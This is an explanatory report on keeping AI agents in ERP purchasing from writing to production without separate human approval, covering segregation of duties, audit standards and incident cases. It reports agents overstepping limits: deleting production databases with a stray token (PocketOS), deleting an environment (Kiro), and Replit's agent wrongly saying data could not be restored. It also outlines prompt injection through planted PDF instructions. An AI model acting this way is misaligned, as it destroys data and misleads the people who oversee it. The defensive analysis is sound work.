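# Separating Staging from Production Approval for AI Agents in Enterprise Systems

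## The records, roles and environments involved

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems are the shared software in which companies keep their orders, stock, invoices and accounts. Companies have begun to connect these systems to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools, including tools that change records. A purchasing agent, for example, might read stock levels, compare suppliers' prices and write an order. Separating staging from production approval means that the agent writes the order somewhere it has no effect, and someone else decides whether it takes effect in the live system. In *When Your AI Procurement Agent Goes Rogue*, Nanda, writing as an adviser on ERP projects, asks whether such an agent can write to the live table of purchase orders or works in a staging environment where a human commits the order. Answering that for a real system requires knowing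 which records a purchase involves, who normally works with them, and when a mistake becomes expensive.

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's agent drafts 2,000 purchase orders a month, worth $8 million in total. Thirty of them (1.5%) contain an error that, if not corrected, would make the company buy the wrong thing, pay the wrong amount or deal with the wrong supplier. These figures, including the error rate, are assumptions. The average order is $4,000, and over 21 working days the agent drafts about 95 orders a day, of which one or two contain such an error.

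One of those drafts is for hydraulic seals. The plant needs 400, and the supplier sells them in boxes of ten at $100 a box, so the right order is 40 boxes for $4,000. The agent has confused seals with boxes and drafted an order for 400 boxes, which would cost $40,000.

### One purchase from request to payment

Buyers and accountants call the whole sequence purchase-to-pay, or procure-to-pay. The Hackett Group's *Purchase-to-pay process* divides it into six stages and Aion Academy's *The 10 standard steps* divides it into ten, but both list the documents in the same order.

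Purchasing starts with a purchase requisition, an internal request to buy. In SAP's *Introduction(P2P - Process)* (2021), the stores department raises the requisition and sends it to the purchasing department; in Amazon Business's account, any employee or department may raise one. The ERP system records the requisition and, after review, its approval status. Nothing outside the company has changed at this point, and a requester who asked for the wrong part can quickly withdraw the request.

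Procurement staff next approve the requisition and send the supplier a purchase order, which fixes the quantity, price, delivery date and payment terms. In a University of South Carolina flowchart, for example, a buyer reviews the procurement method and approves the order in PeopleSoft, the university's ERP system, and a $10,000 threshold determines whether a second approver must also agree. Sending the order is the first step with an external effect, meaning a result outside the company's own records. A buyer can delete the order before it is sent, but after that the supplier has a say, and one that has already packed 400 boxes may charge for a cancellation or refuse it. Lapasar's *The Procure-to-Pay Cycle Explained* says the order "becomes the contract", which is a reasonable working rule, although legally an order often binds only once the supplier accepts it.

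When the seals arrive, the receiving team records a goods receipt, noting what came, how much and in what condition. IBM's *What is procure to pay (P2P)?* adds an inspection against the specification. The receipt increases the recorded stock and usually the company's recorded liability to the supplier. Only three of Aion Academy's ten steps (goods receipt, invoice approval and payment) post entries to the accounts, and it counts the other seven as controls. A clerk can undo the bookkeeping with a reversal, a new entry that cancels the earlier one and leaves both on record. The boxes still have to go back by truck, if the plant has not opened them.

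The supplier then sends an invoice, and the accounts payable team enters it. Medius, which sells software to such teams, says that procurement's work ends when the goods arrive, accounts payable's begins when the invoice arrives, and the two teams use different systems and have different ideas of when a purchase is finished. An unapproved invoice is easy to reject, but once someone approves it, the debt is recorded in the accounts, and correcting it takes a credit note or a reversal.

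Before paying a supplier, accounts payable runs a three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the receiving report and the invoice, and holds the invoice if they disagree. For some purchases, the University of South Carolina uses a two-way match, which compares only the order and the invoice. A successful match changes little in the records except the invoice's status, but that status allows the invoice to be paid.

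The match would not catch the error in the seal order. Amazon Business points out that every field of the order becomes the baseline for later matching. If the order is for 400 boxes, the supplier ships 400, the warehouse counts 400 and the invoice bills for 400. All three documents agree, and the company pays $40,000. The match is good at finding places where the supplier or the warehouse departed from the order, but it cannot detect that the order itself was wrong. Unless someone catches a drafting error before the order is sent, the company has to rely on a storekeeper to question the number of seals.

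Payment is the last step in the cycle. Finance staff release it, the bank transfers the money, and the ledger records the debt as paid. The company can reverse the ledger entry immediately, but it gets the money back only if the recipient or a bank returns it.

All these transactions draw on master data, records that no single purchase creates and that SAP's introduction to the process separates from the transactions themselves. Supplier master data is the standing record of each supplier, typically its name, address, tax number, payment terms and bank account. Changing the bank account moves no money that day, but it redirects every later payment to that supplier, including payments for orders that several people checked carefully. Nanda describes how an agent could make this change after reading a quotation or onboarding form in a PDF that contains planted instructions. A company that ranked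 its agent's permissions by the dollar value of each write would wrongly put this one near the bottom.

### Production, staging and sandbox

Production is the live system, whose records the company and its suppliers act on. Staging holds proposed changes for checking, without affecting production. A proposed record in staging is a draft, and committing it makes it take effect in production or in the outside world. ERP products have their own verbs for committing. A user of Microsoft's Business Central posts an invoice, while a buyer in PeopleSoft dispatches an order, so anyone reading a vendor's permission list has to work out which verbs mean committing.

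In this report, "staging" means only that a proposed change is held for a decision, whether in a separate database or as a draft inside the ERP system. Software teams also use the word for a full copy of a system on which they test a new release.

A sandbox is an environment with enforced limits on what the software inside it can read, change or reach, whatever the software attempts. It serves a different purpose from staging, but writers on the subject use the two terms interchangeably. Under the words "Separate the sandbox from production", Nanda describes staging, with an agent that drafts orders and flags exceptions and a separate approval step before anything reaches production. ERP vendors also use "sandbox" to mean a non-production environment for trials. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* tells administrators to switch on outgoing web requests for the agent in sandbox environments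 only. That environment evidently restricts what software can reach, though an administrator can lift the restriction with a toggle.

A sandbox and a staging area serve different purposes. If the invented manufacturer's agent runs in a sandbox with no staging area, the order for 400 boxes cannot reach the supplier, but neither can the 1,970 sound orders, because no one can review and commit them. With a staging area and no sandbox, the draft goes to the review queue as it should. But if the agent's login can also write to the production table, only its instructions stop it from writing the next order there directly.

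The limits have to cover more than the ERP database. Microsoft describes a Supplier Communications Agent that can email vendors to chase a confirmation or ask about a late delivery, either sending the email immediately or saving it as a draft for a person to review. A sent email may not change any ERP record, but the supplier can still act on it, so it is an external effect just as a dispatched order is.

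Every write in an ERP system happens under a login. A service account is a login that software uses instead of a person, and its permissions limit what an agent can do there. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for the Supplier Communications Agent. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, that agent also has its own user identity, each of its actions is logged under that identity, and administrators assign the permission sets that it cannot exceed. In the set-up guide for the preview version, however, the agent runs as a background task in the context of the user who activated it. The two descriptions may apply to different versions. It is worth checking which one applies to an installed copy, because when software runs under a person's login, the log may not show whether the person or the software made a change.

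### What ERP vendors ship

Microsoft, Oracle and SAP all offer agents for parts of this cycle. Most of the detail comes from the vendors' own documents, which describe how the products should behave but seldom how often they make mistakes. For example, Microsoft reports testing its Payables Agent against human reviewers on hundreds of invoice scenarios, but gives no accuracy figure in the FAQ.

That agent is the clearest example of drafting without committing. Microsoft says it watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, identifies the supplier, suggests accounts for each line and creates a draft purchase invoice. It never posts the invoice, and a person must approve creating a supplier record or converting a draft into a purchase invoice. Microsoft's Procurement Agent, still a preview, works on existing orders. According to Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)*, it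 reads supplier emails, picks out the fields a supplier wants to change and estimates the effect on stock and deliveries. A purchaser then decides whether to apply the change. Microsoft says the agent automates half of the email traffic about purchase orders at one customer, the New Zealand cooperative Farmlands, and forecasts that it will save about 20 hours a week there.

Oracle has agents at both ends of the purchasing cycle. *Launch Quote to Purchase Requisition Assistant from Menu* describes an agent that automatically turns a supplier's quotation into a requisition and emails the user the result. *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* states that a user must always review and confirm draft recommendations, offers and schedules before any action.

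Oracle's Payables Agent checks each new invoice for anomalies and halts the ones it flags until a user cancels, corrects or releases them. Unflagged invoices can proceed through validation and towards payment as normal, according to Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control*. A company's ordinary invoice approvals may still apply later, but the agent itself lets through any incorrect invoice that triggers no rule. It is unclear how many customers can use the agent. Oracle calls it generally available in release 26B on its blog but describes it as being in "controlled availability" in its feature guide, a conflict that a customer pointed out on Oracle's forum in *Payables Agent - General Availability* (2026).

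Causey (2025), writing as an Oracle senior vice president in *The Dawn of Touchless Finance Operations*, described a ledger agent that supplies draft journal entries for review and approval. In a product list, Oracle now describes the Ledger Agent as auto-creating adjustment journals, whereas Oracle's *Ledger Agent for Agentic AI-Powered General Ledger Experience* focuses on monitoring and answering questions. "Create" could mean drafting an entry or posting it, so a buyer should ask which Oracle means.

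SAP claims to automate later steps in the cycle. In its Sapphire 2026 news guide, SAP (2026) announced a Buying Assistant that automates the consolidation of orders, a Receiving Assistant that automatically creates goods receipts and a Financial Closing Assistant that automates postings. It planned to make the first two generally available in September 2026 and the third in the second quarter. In October, SAP (2026) quoted the head of procurement at Novartis, who said the drugmaker had recently launched a pilot of another of these products, the Sourcing Assistant. SAP Japan began a phased general release of its standard agents on December 1, with support for human confirmation and approval, according to Mynavi News' *SAPジャパン、基幹業務向けAIエージェントの提供を開始* (2026). A given customer may not use that support, because customers decide how independently the assistants act, as Aydın Ayvacı reports in *SAP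 CEO’su Klein*.

Vendors also sell that independence as a feature. In April, Oracle (2026) introduced applications that "can make and execute decisions" within business processes. DBTA's *Oracle Debuts Fusion Agentic Applications* describes them as carrying out routine actions within guardrails and bringing people only exceptions and decisions that need judgment. By October, Oracle listed 25 applications on a newer runtime as available, several of which prepare actions for a team to approve. One moves configuration changes from test to production. It assembles the changes in a report that people can review, then executes the steps they approve. If an order for 400 boxes of seals went through an application that carries out routine actions on its own, it would stop only if a rule flagged it as unusual. An application that requires approval would hold the order for a person, who might not notice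 that the unit was boxes.

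## Why unchecked write access is a control failure whoever holds it

A wrong record can get into a live ERP system through a mistake, fraud, or an outsider taking over an honest party's access. At the hypothetical manufacturer, the order for 400 boxes of seals is a mistake. A buyer might commit fraud by ordering at twice the market price from his brother-in-law's company. An outsider could use the buyer's password, or plant instructions in a quotation that the agent reads, to change the bank account listed for a supplier and collect the next payment.

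Companies usually address these problems separately, with training, background checks and passwords. But a single login that can both draft and commit an order allows all three. Whoever makes a mistake is the only one in a position to notice it, a dishonest buyer can approve his own fraud, and a hijacker needs to capture only one login. If someone else must approve the order, a mistake gets through only if the approver also misses it, a dishonest buyer needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and a hijacker needs to capture a second login or deceive its owner.

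This is the argument for segregation of duties, the rule that no single party may control a sensitive transaction from start to finish. The argument holds even if whoever has write access is careful and honest. If the manufacturer's agent can commit its own orders, the company has no means of stopping a bad one, even if the agent has never placed one.

### Defects of design and defects of operation

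Auditors reason in much the same way. *AS 2201*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of listed companies in the United States, treats a control as deficient when its design or operation does not allow managers or employees, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit* reproduces a fuller definition of a design deficiency from a related American standard. A design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would fail to meet its objective even when it worked as designed. Operation is deficient if people do not carry out a well-designed control as intended, or if the person who carries it out lacks the authority or competence to do so.

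The manufacturer could have a defect in either the design or the operation of its control. If its agent writes straight to the production table and nobody approves the orders, the control is missing, which is a design defect. If the company then requires approval only for orders above $50,000, the $40,000 seal order still goes through unapproved when everyone follows the rule, so the design is still defective. If the company extends approval to every order, but the approver clears the week's queue on Friday afternoon without opening anything, the defect is in the control's operation, though its design may be sound. The two defects need different repairs, because training the approver is useless while the agent can bypass her, and removing the agent's access doesn't make her read the orders.

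Under AS 2201, a control can count as effective despite some deviations, although a list of deficiencies from the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer includes a deviation rate higher than the auditor expected. The severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and on how large the misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. To judge the possible size, auditors look at the total of transactions exposed. For the manufacturer, that total is $8 million a month, so a clean record so far would not make the gap a minor one.

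If the company orders 400 boxes, receives them and pays $40,000, its financial statements will be correct even though it has spent $36,000 on seals it does not need. An external auditor might therefore see no deficiency in financial reporting. To prevent the waste, the company has to set a wider objective than its auditor's, such as requiring someone other than the drafter to agree to each order before it takes effect. Under that objective, an agent that can commit its own orders is a control failure from the day it receives the access.

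### Where the principle comes from

The computing version of the rule dates to 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing systems that protect information. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one because different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. These roughly correspond to the mistake, the hijacking and the fraud described above. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings of possible trouble, not absolute rules.

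The benefit of having separate drafting and approving roles in an ERP system comes from assigning them to different accounts. If one service account has both roles, an attacker who compromises it can draft a change and approve it.

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that research on data security had served the military's need for secrecy at the expense of businesses' need for reliable records. They proposed a policy based on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which covers a meeting held that October. A well-formed transaction changes data only through a procedure that keeps the data consistent. For example, a clerk posts an invoice through a program that writes both the debit and the credit,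 and cannot type a new balance directly into the ledger.

A purchasing system needs both separation and well-formed transactions. The order for 400 boxes is well formed, with a real supplier, a valid part number and a total that equals quantity times price, so a program that checks only consistency will accept it. Someone has to ask whether the plant wants 4,000 seals. But even a careful approval gives little protection if the drafter can edit the approved record afterwards.

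In his 2026 essay, Nanda applied the principle to AI agents in purchasing and called unchecked write access to production a control failure "regardless of who - or what - holds it". He has seen a buyer both create a service order and confirm that the supplier had delivered, while finance handled the invoice. That gave one person control of two of the three documents in the three-way match, and the practice continued even though everyone knew about it and the auditors had flagged it. Nanda argues that if an agent takes over a process with this gap, it may control all three documents. It may also be missing from the report that lists conflicting duties, because it uses a service account that the report wasn't designed to cover. This is one consultant's experience and he gives no count of companies, but any company can check whether its own conflict report includes the agent's login.

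### What a second check is worth

Let p be the share of drafts that contain a serious error, and q the share of those errors that the checker misses. A wrong order reaches production only if the draft contains an error and the checker misses it, so if these two events are independent, the committed error rate is p × q.

The manufacturer's p is 1.5%. Suppose the approver is not especially good at the job and misses one bad draft in four, so q is 25%. Then p × q is 0.375%, and out of 2,000 orders a month the company commits 7.5 wrong ones instead of 30.

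Independence here means that the cause of the drafter's error does not make the checker more likely to miss it. A company will usually estimate q from assorted errors, perhaps including some planted as a test. But the errors in the real queue are those the drafter missed, and a checker who resembles the drafter will tend to miss them too. A second copy of the same AI model may misread the pack size just as the first did. A human approver may do no better if she checks it against the same supplier record and that record wrongly lists the seals as sold singly. If the plant manager judges both buyer and approver by how quickly parts arrive, neither has much reason to hold up an order that looks too big.

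A simple model shows how much it matters when the same cause of error affects both the drafter and the checker. Suppose 30 drafted orders a month are wrong, and let s be the share of those errors whose cause also affects the checker. If she misses all of those and 25% of the rest, the number of wrong orders committed each month is 30 × (s + (1 − s) × 25%).

| Errors with a shared cause (s) | Wrong orders stopped | Wrong orders committed |
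|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 18 | 12 |
| 50% | 11.25 | 18.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 |

Assuming that the approver misses every shared error is harsh, but the model is still useful for comparing ways to reduce errors. At s = 50%, making the approver twice as careful, so that she misses only 12.5% of the other errors, cuts committed errors from 18.75 to about 16.9. Halving the shared causes instead, say by giving her the supplier's own catalog to check against, cuts them to about 13.1. Past a certain point, giving the approver different information works better than asking her to be more careful.

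The formula works for mistakes but not for fraud, because a cheat will draft orders that he expects the approver to approve without close checking. His q could therefore be far above 25%. Separation still makes him depend on another person's inattention, which he cannot be sure of.

### Knight Capital and Samsung Securities

Two expensive failures at securities firms, neither involving an AI agent, show what unchecked writes can do. One was at Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading made up about 10% of the volume in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

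Starting on July 27, 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to one server. No second technician reviewed the work, and no written procedure required a review. The missed server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once activated it. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that signaled to the old function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterward.

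On August 1 the old function processed 212 customer orders and kept sending trades for them after they were complete. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. It ended up with an unwanted net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, and lost over $460 million. While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began to make the same error. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

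A person wrote to the production servers and a script wrote to the market, both without a check. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. That is a judgment in hindsight, and it depends on the independence condition, because a second technician working from a list of only seven servers would have found nothing wrong.

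According to the SEC, the violation began no later than July 14, 2011, more than a year before the loss. Knight reviewed its controls around that time, but mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so it did not notice that it had no control for that case.

The error at Samsung Securities, a South Korean broker, looks a lot like the seal order. In April 2018 the firm meant to pay a dividend of 1,000 won for each share in its employee ownership plan, but it used the wrong unit and credited 1,000 shares instead. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident* puts the total at 2,812,950,000 shares, worth 111.9 trillion won at the previous day's closing price. The intended dividend works out at about 2.8 billion won, so the mistake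 multiplied its value by about 40,000.

Some employees sold the shares, and the price fell by as much as 11.7% during the day. The Korean Financial Services Commission's *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018) reports that the firm needed 37 minutes to halt trading in the shares after recognizing the error, and almost an hour to withdraw them from employees' accounts. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Securities Employees Convicted by Supreme Court for 'Ghost Stock' Sales*, the sellers never received the proceeds, because they could not withdraw the money for three trading days.

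BloombergQuint's *Samsung Securities CEO Resigns After $105 Billion Stock Blunder* attributes the mistake to one employee. The regulator's statement leaves open whether a second person approved the entry, so the case is weaker evidence than Knight's that a second person helps. It better supports the need for automatic limits alongside human checks. The firm's systems accepted an entry for tens of times more shares than its articles of incorporation allowed it to issue, and a fixed ceiling would have blocked that entry. The regulator's remedies included a cap on manual share transfers, separate systems for cash and stock dividends, and an emergency button to halt trades.

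The Korea Times (2018) reported that the regulator barred the firm from serving new investors for six months, fined it 144 million won and suspended its chief executive for three months. South Korea's Supreme Court later ordered the firm to pay about 1.86 billion won to the National Pension Service, which had lost money when the price fell. That was half of the assessed damages, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*.

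Both cases are famous because they were disasters, so a company can't use them to estimate how often unchecked access leads to a loss. Share trades also take effect in seconds, whereas the manufacturer might have a day or two to call a supplier and cancel.

### What changes when an agent holds the access

An agent acts faster than a clerk and in greater volume. The SEC wrote of automated trading that, without controls, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", and purchasing has a slower version of the same problem. If suppliers take ten working days to deliver, the manufacturer's agent will have drafted about 950 orders by the time its first wrong one reaches a storekeeper who might question it. At a serious-error rate of 1.5%, about 14 of those orders will be wrong. If the cause is systematic, such as a misread unit field, the agent will have repeated the error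 for every supplier that sells by the box. The volume also adds to the work of the approver, who has 95 drafts a day to read.

A clerk who found a line in a supplier's PDF telling her to change the supplier's bank account would probably think it odd, but an agent receives both its task and the PDF as text, and may take the planted line as part of the task. Nanda mentions a demonstration in which five crafted documents in an AI system's knowledge base manipulated its decisions 90% of the time. He doesn't name the researchers, and a knowledge base is not a purchasing system, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would work on the manufacturer's agent. Nanda compares the attack to fraud with forged supplier letters, which people fall for too, but here the attacker can use the agent's access without stealing its login. If a second agent checks the draft by reading the same PDF, the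 planted text can reach the checker as well, and s rises.

An ERP system carries out a write from any login that has permission, and 400 boxes of seals cost $40,000 whether a clerk, a script or an agent ordered them. When coding agents deleted live databases in the incidents at Replit and PocketOS, they used access that a hurried administrator could have used to do the same damage.

### Objections

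Even if an agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaces, as its seller may claim, removing the approver can let more bad orders through. Suppose the clerk drafts 2,000 orders a month and gets 3% wrong, while the agent gets 1.5% wrong. An approver who independently misses a quarter of the errors would let through 15 of the clerk's 60 bad orders, but the agent working alone would commit 30. The agent would need an error rate below 0.75% to do better than the clerk and approver together. Some agents may manage that, though a buyer would want to see it measured on the company's own orders. A low average error rate is also a poor guide to how the agent will handle a poisoned quotation, because its usual accuracy was measured on honest documents.

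Under AS 2201, a smaller company with too few accounting staff to separate duties may use alternative controls, and the auditor judges whether they are effective. The PCAOB requires a compensating control to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. A monthly comparison of spending with the budget, for example, would be too coarse to find the seal order, because the extra $36,000 is less than half a percent of the manufacturer's monthly purchases. Review after the fact can sometimes replace approval if it happens while the company can still undo the transaction.

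An agent may make separation easier for a firm where one bookkeeper used to draft and send every order. She can let the agent draft the orders, then check them for mistakes before approving them. This does not prevent fraud by the bookkeeper, however. If she both writes the agent's instructions and approves its drafts, she still controls the order from start to finish, and the owner would have to approve at least new suppliers and changes of bank account.

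The last objection, that the extra step costs more than it saves, is sometimes right, depending on the numbers. Suppose that reviewing an order takes two minutes and the approver costs $45 an hour. Reviewing two thousand orders takes about 67 hours, or $3,000 a month. If she stops 22.5 wrong orders, the review saves money when the average error would have cost more than $133. If half the errors share a cause, she stops 11.25 and the break-even is $267. An average order is worth $4,000, and the seal mistake alone would waste $36,000, so review is clearly worth the cost for the manufacturer, even allowing for late deliveries while drafts wait in the queue.

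When a company's agent reorders $30 boxes of printer paper that the supplier takes back for free, having a person approve each order costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. The company might reasonably let the agent commit these orders without human approval, provided that software the agent cannot change restricts the items it can buy, the supplier it can use and the amount it can spend each month.

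## Finding what the agent can write and removing its access to production

Before a company can put an approval step between an agent and production, it must know every way the agent can write there. The agent's own login is the obvious one, but often nobody has listed the others. The company first finds each one and determines what it can change. It then checks the results against its separation-of-duties rules and removes the agent's write access to production.

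### Listing the identities

The hypothetical manufacturer's purchasing agent has its own account in the ERP system. It may also use a service account the IT department set up for other software, such as the warehouse scanners. If it runs inside an employee's browser or terminal, it can use whatever that employee has logged in to. It can also use any token it finds in a file. A token is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password.

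In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company that runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment when it hit a mismatched credential. The agent set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent one request. The volume held both the production database and its own backups, and the request deleted everything in nine seconds.

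The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Techzine reported that the recent data could not be fully recovered, probably based on what Crane knew when he posted. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its programming interface (API), as it already did for those made in its dashboard, and it also delays deleting the backups.

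Other companies shouldn't count on the same recovery. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for similar help. Someone replied that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps snapshots to protect against that. A wrong write in an ERP system is closer to this customer's case, because it also changes data inside the database.

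An agent working in an employee's session can change production without finding a stray token. In December 2025, a cost-reporting service at Amazon Web Services (AWS) went down, and the Financial Times and Amazon disagree about why, according to GeekWire. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer inquired about it. The newspaper and Amazon also dispute a second incident, which Amazon says happened in a part of the company outside AWS.

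Amazon and its employees give similar accounts of the agent's access. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that, according to employees, Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Either way, Kiro could change production through one engineer's role. According to The Decoder, Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence because any developer tool could have caused the same problem. That may well be true, but the role needed fixing whatever tool was using it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access at AWS.

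Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute in March over AI's role in a run of outages. A briefing note for a meeting of engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a system that let an engineering team's mistake spread too far.

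To find this kind of access, the manufacturer's IT staff can start by listing every login in the ERP log that has written a record from the agent's machine in the past three months. The list will miss logins the agent could use but hasn't, so someone should also sign in to the machine as the agent and search everything it can read for passwords and tokens, including old configuration files and browser profiles. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), an article for the accounting firm PwC, also recommends that companies count the agents business users have built with low-code tools, which the IT department may not know about.

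Other software that the purchasing agent can trigger belongs on the list too. If a message from the purchasing agent is enough to make a warehouse agent post a goods receipt, then the purchasing agent can post goods receipts.

### What each identity can change

A credential's name is poor evidence of what it can do. Crane had created his token to add and remove web domains and writes that he had no idea it could delete a volume.

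Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have created a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but that the screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's token had the broadest scope available. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works. The only limits he mentions on what a token can do are for OAuth, which lets third-party apps act on a user's behalf. A token for managing production domains has to work in production, and from his description, a project token that worked there could probably still have deleted the volume.

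So the manufacturer needs to check what each identity may change in each system, one record type at a time. If a system can't list a token's permissions, it is safest to assume the token can do anything its owner can. Suppose the search finds the following.

| Identity | Why the agent has it | What it can change in production |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own ERP account | To draft orders | Create and send purchase orders |
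| Warehouse service account | To read stock levels | Post goods receipts, adjust stock |
| Supplier clerk's logged-in session | To fill in onboarding forms | Create suppliers, change their bank accounts |
| Token in an old configuration file | Nobody gave it to the agent | Enter and approve invoices |

A list of "agent accounts" would show only the first row. Even in that row, the permission allows more than the purpose requires, perhaps because somebody copied a buyer's role to save time.

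### Adding the agent to the conflict matrix

Companies that separate duties usually keep a matrix of who can do what, with people or roles as rows and duties as columns. At the manufacturer each person holds one duty, so the matrix shows no conflicts until a row is added for the agent.

| | Create supplier | Create order | Confirm receipt | Approve invoice | Release payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
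| Supplier clerk | Yes | | | | |
| Buyer | | Yes | | | |
| Storekeeper | | | Yes | | |
| Accounts payable clerk | | | | Yes | |
| Treasurer | | | | | Yes |
| **Agent, before** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | |
| Agent, after | Draft only | Draft only | | | |
| Commit service, after | If approved | If approved | | | |

Before the change, the agent can create a supplier that doesn't exist and order from it. It can order 400 boxes of seals and confirm that they arrived, or confirm a delivery that never came and approve the bill for it. It can therefore create or approve all three documents in the three-way match. The agent can't release a payment, but the treasurer pays what the match has cleared.

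The agent needs a single row that combines all its identities. If the manufacturer's conflict report gives each of the agent's four logins its own row, each row lists only one duty and the report shows no conflict.

If the agent drafts both suppliers and orders, a weaker form of the problem remains. An instruction planted in one PDF could lead the agent to draft a false supplier and then a plausible first order to it. Whoever checks the order will see that it matches the supplier record. The manufacturer can guard against this by sending the two drafts to different approvers and having whoever approves the supplier confirm its details from a source other than the PDF.

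Only the commit service holds the credential for writing to production, and it also has two duties in its row. The company accepts the two duties together because the service checks for an approval before each write. The company could still give the service separate credentials for suppliers and orders, so that an intruder who stole one could not use it for both.

### Conflicts that appear only across systems

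Some conflicts don't show up in any one system's matrix. Acciarri and Sullivan illustrate this with a technology company that runs four agents. The company keeps its sales records in Salesforce. When an agent there closes a deal, an Oracle agent posts the revenue, an SAP agent buys any outside services needed to fulfil the contract, and a Workday agent updates the salesperson's commission. Each agent has permission for its own step, and every access review passes.

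But the Oracle agent posts the revenue before the cost of the outside services is fully visible, and the Workday agent raises commissions based on the same deals. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 cases in which the company paid more in commission than it earned on the deal. The company is unnamed and the story seems to be an illustration, so the 87 cases are not evidence of how often this happens.

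According to the paper, the controls in this story "didn't fail" because nobody had built them for such a chain. But by the auditors' definition, a missing control is a deficiency of design. The chain needed a check that compared the commission with the margin after all costs, and would have needed it even if four clerks had done the work. Clerks might have noticed the problem sooner, since one of them might have asked what the deal was worth. Removing one agent's access would not have added the check. The company has to choose a point in the chain where someone sees the whole transaction and can stop it.

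The manufacturer could have a simpler version of this conflict. Suppose suppliers keep their details in a web portal, and the ERP system imports the changes each night. The agent has no permission to change suppliers in the ERP system, so the ERP conflict report shows no conflict. But the agent can edit the portal, and a new bank account it enters there will be in production by morning. To catch this, whoever fills in the matrix has to follow each duty to every place where a change can begin. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend giving transactions a shared identifier across systems, which makes the path easier to trace afterwards. They also want companies to control the software that passes tasks between agents as strictly as any system with a large effect on the accounts.

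### Removing the production writes

At the manufacturer, each identity in the inventory needs a different fix. IT staff remove the agent account's permission to create and send orders, and let it write drafts in staging instead. They give the agent a read-only login for stock levels, so that only the warehouse scanners use the scanners' service account. The agent also stops working in the supplier clerk's session and writes proposed supplier details to staging.

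Deleting the old file doesn't disable the token in it, because copies may survive in a backup or on somebody's laptop. IT staff have to revoke the token in the system that issued it. If the invoice scanner still needs a token, they issue a new one and store it where the agent can't read it. Copied credentials can be hard to keep track of. On Replit, a platform for building apps with an AI agent, copying an older app also copied its database address and password, so both apps used the same data. Replit says it shut down those shared databases only in June 2026.

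In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building with it. SaaStr says the losses included 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It says the biggest issue was that the app used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realized. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but posts quoted in the AI Incident Database show that he tried a rollback and it worked.

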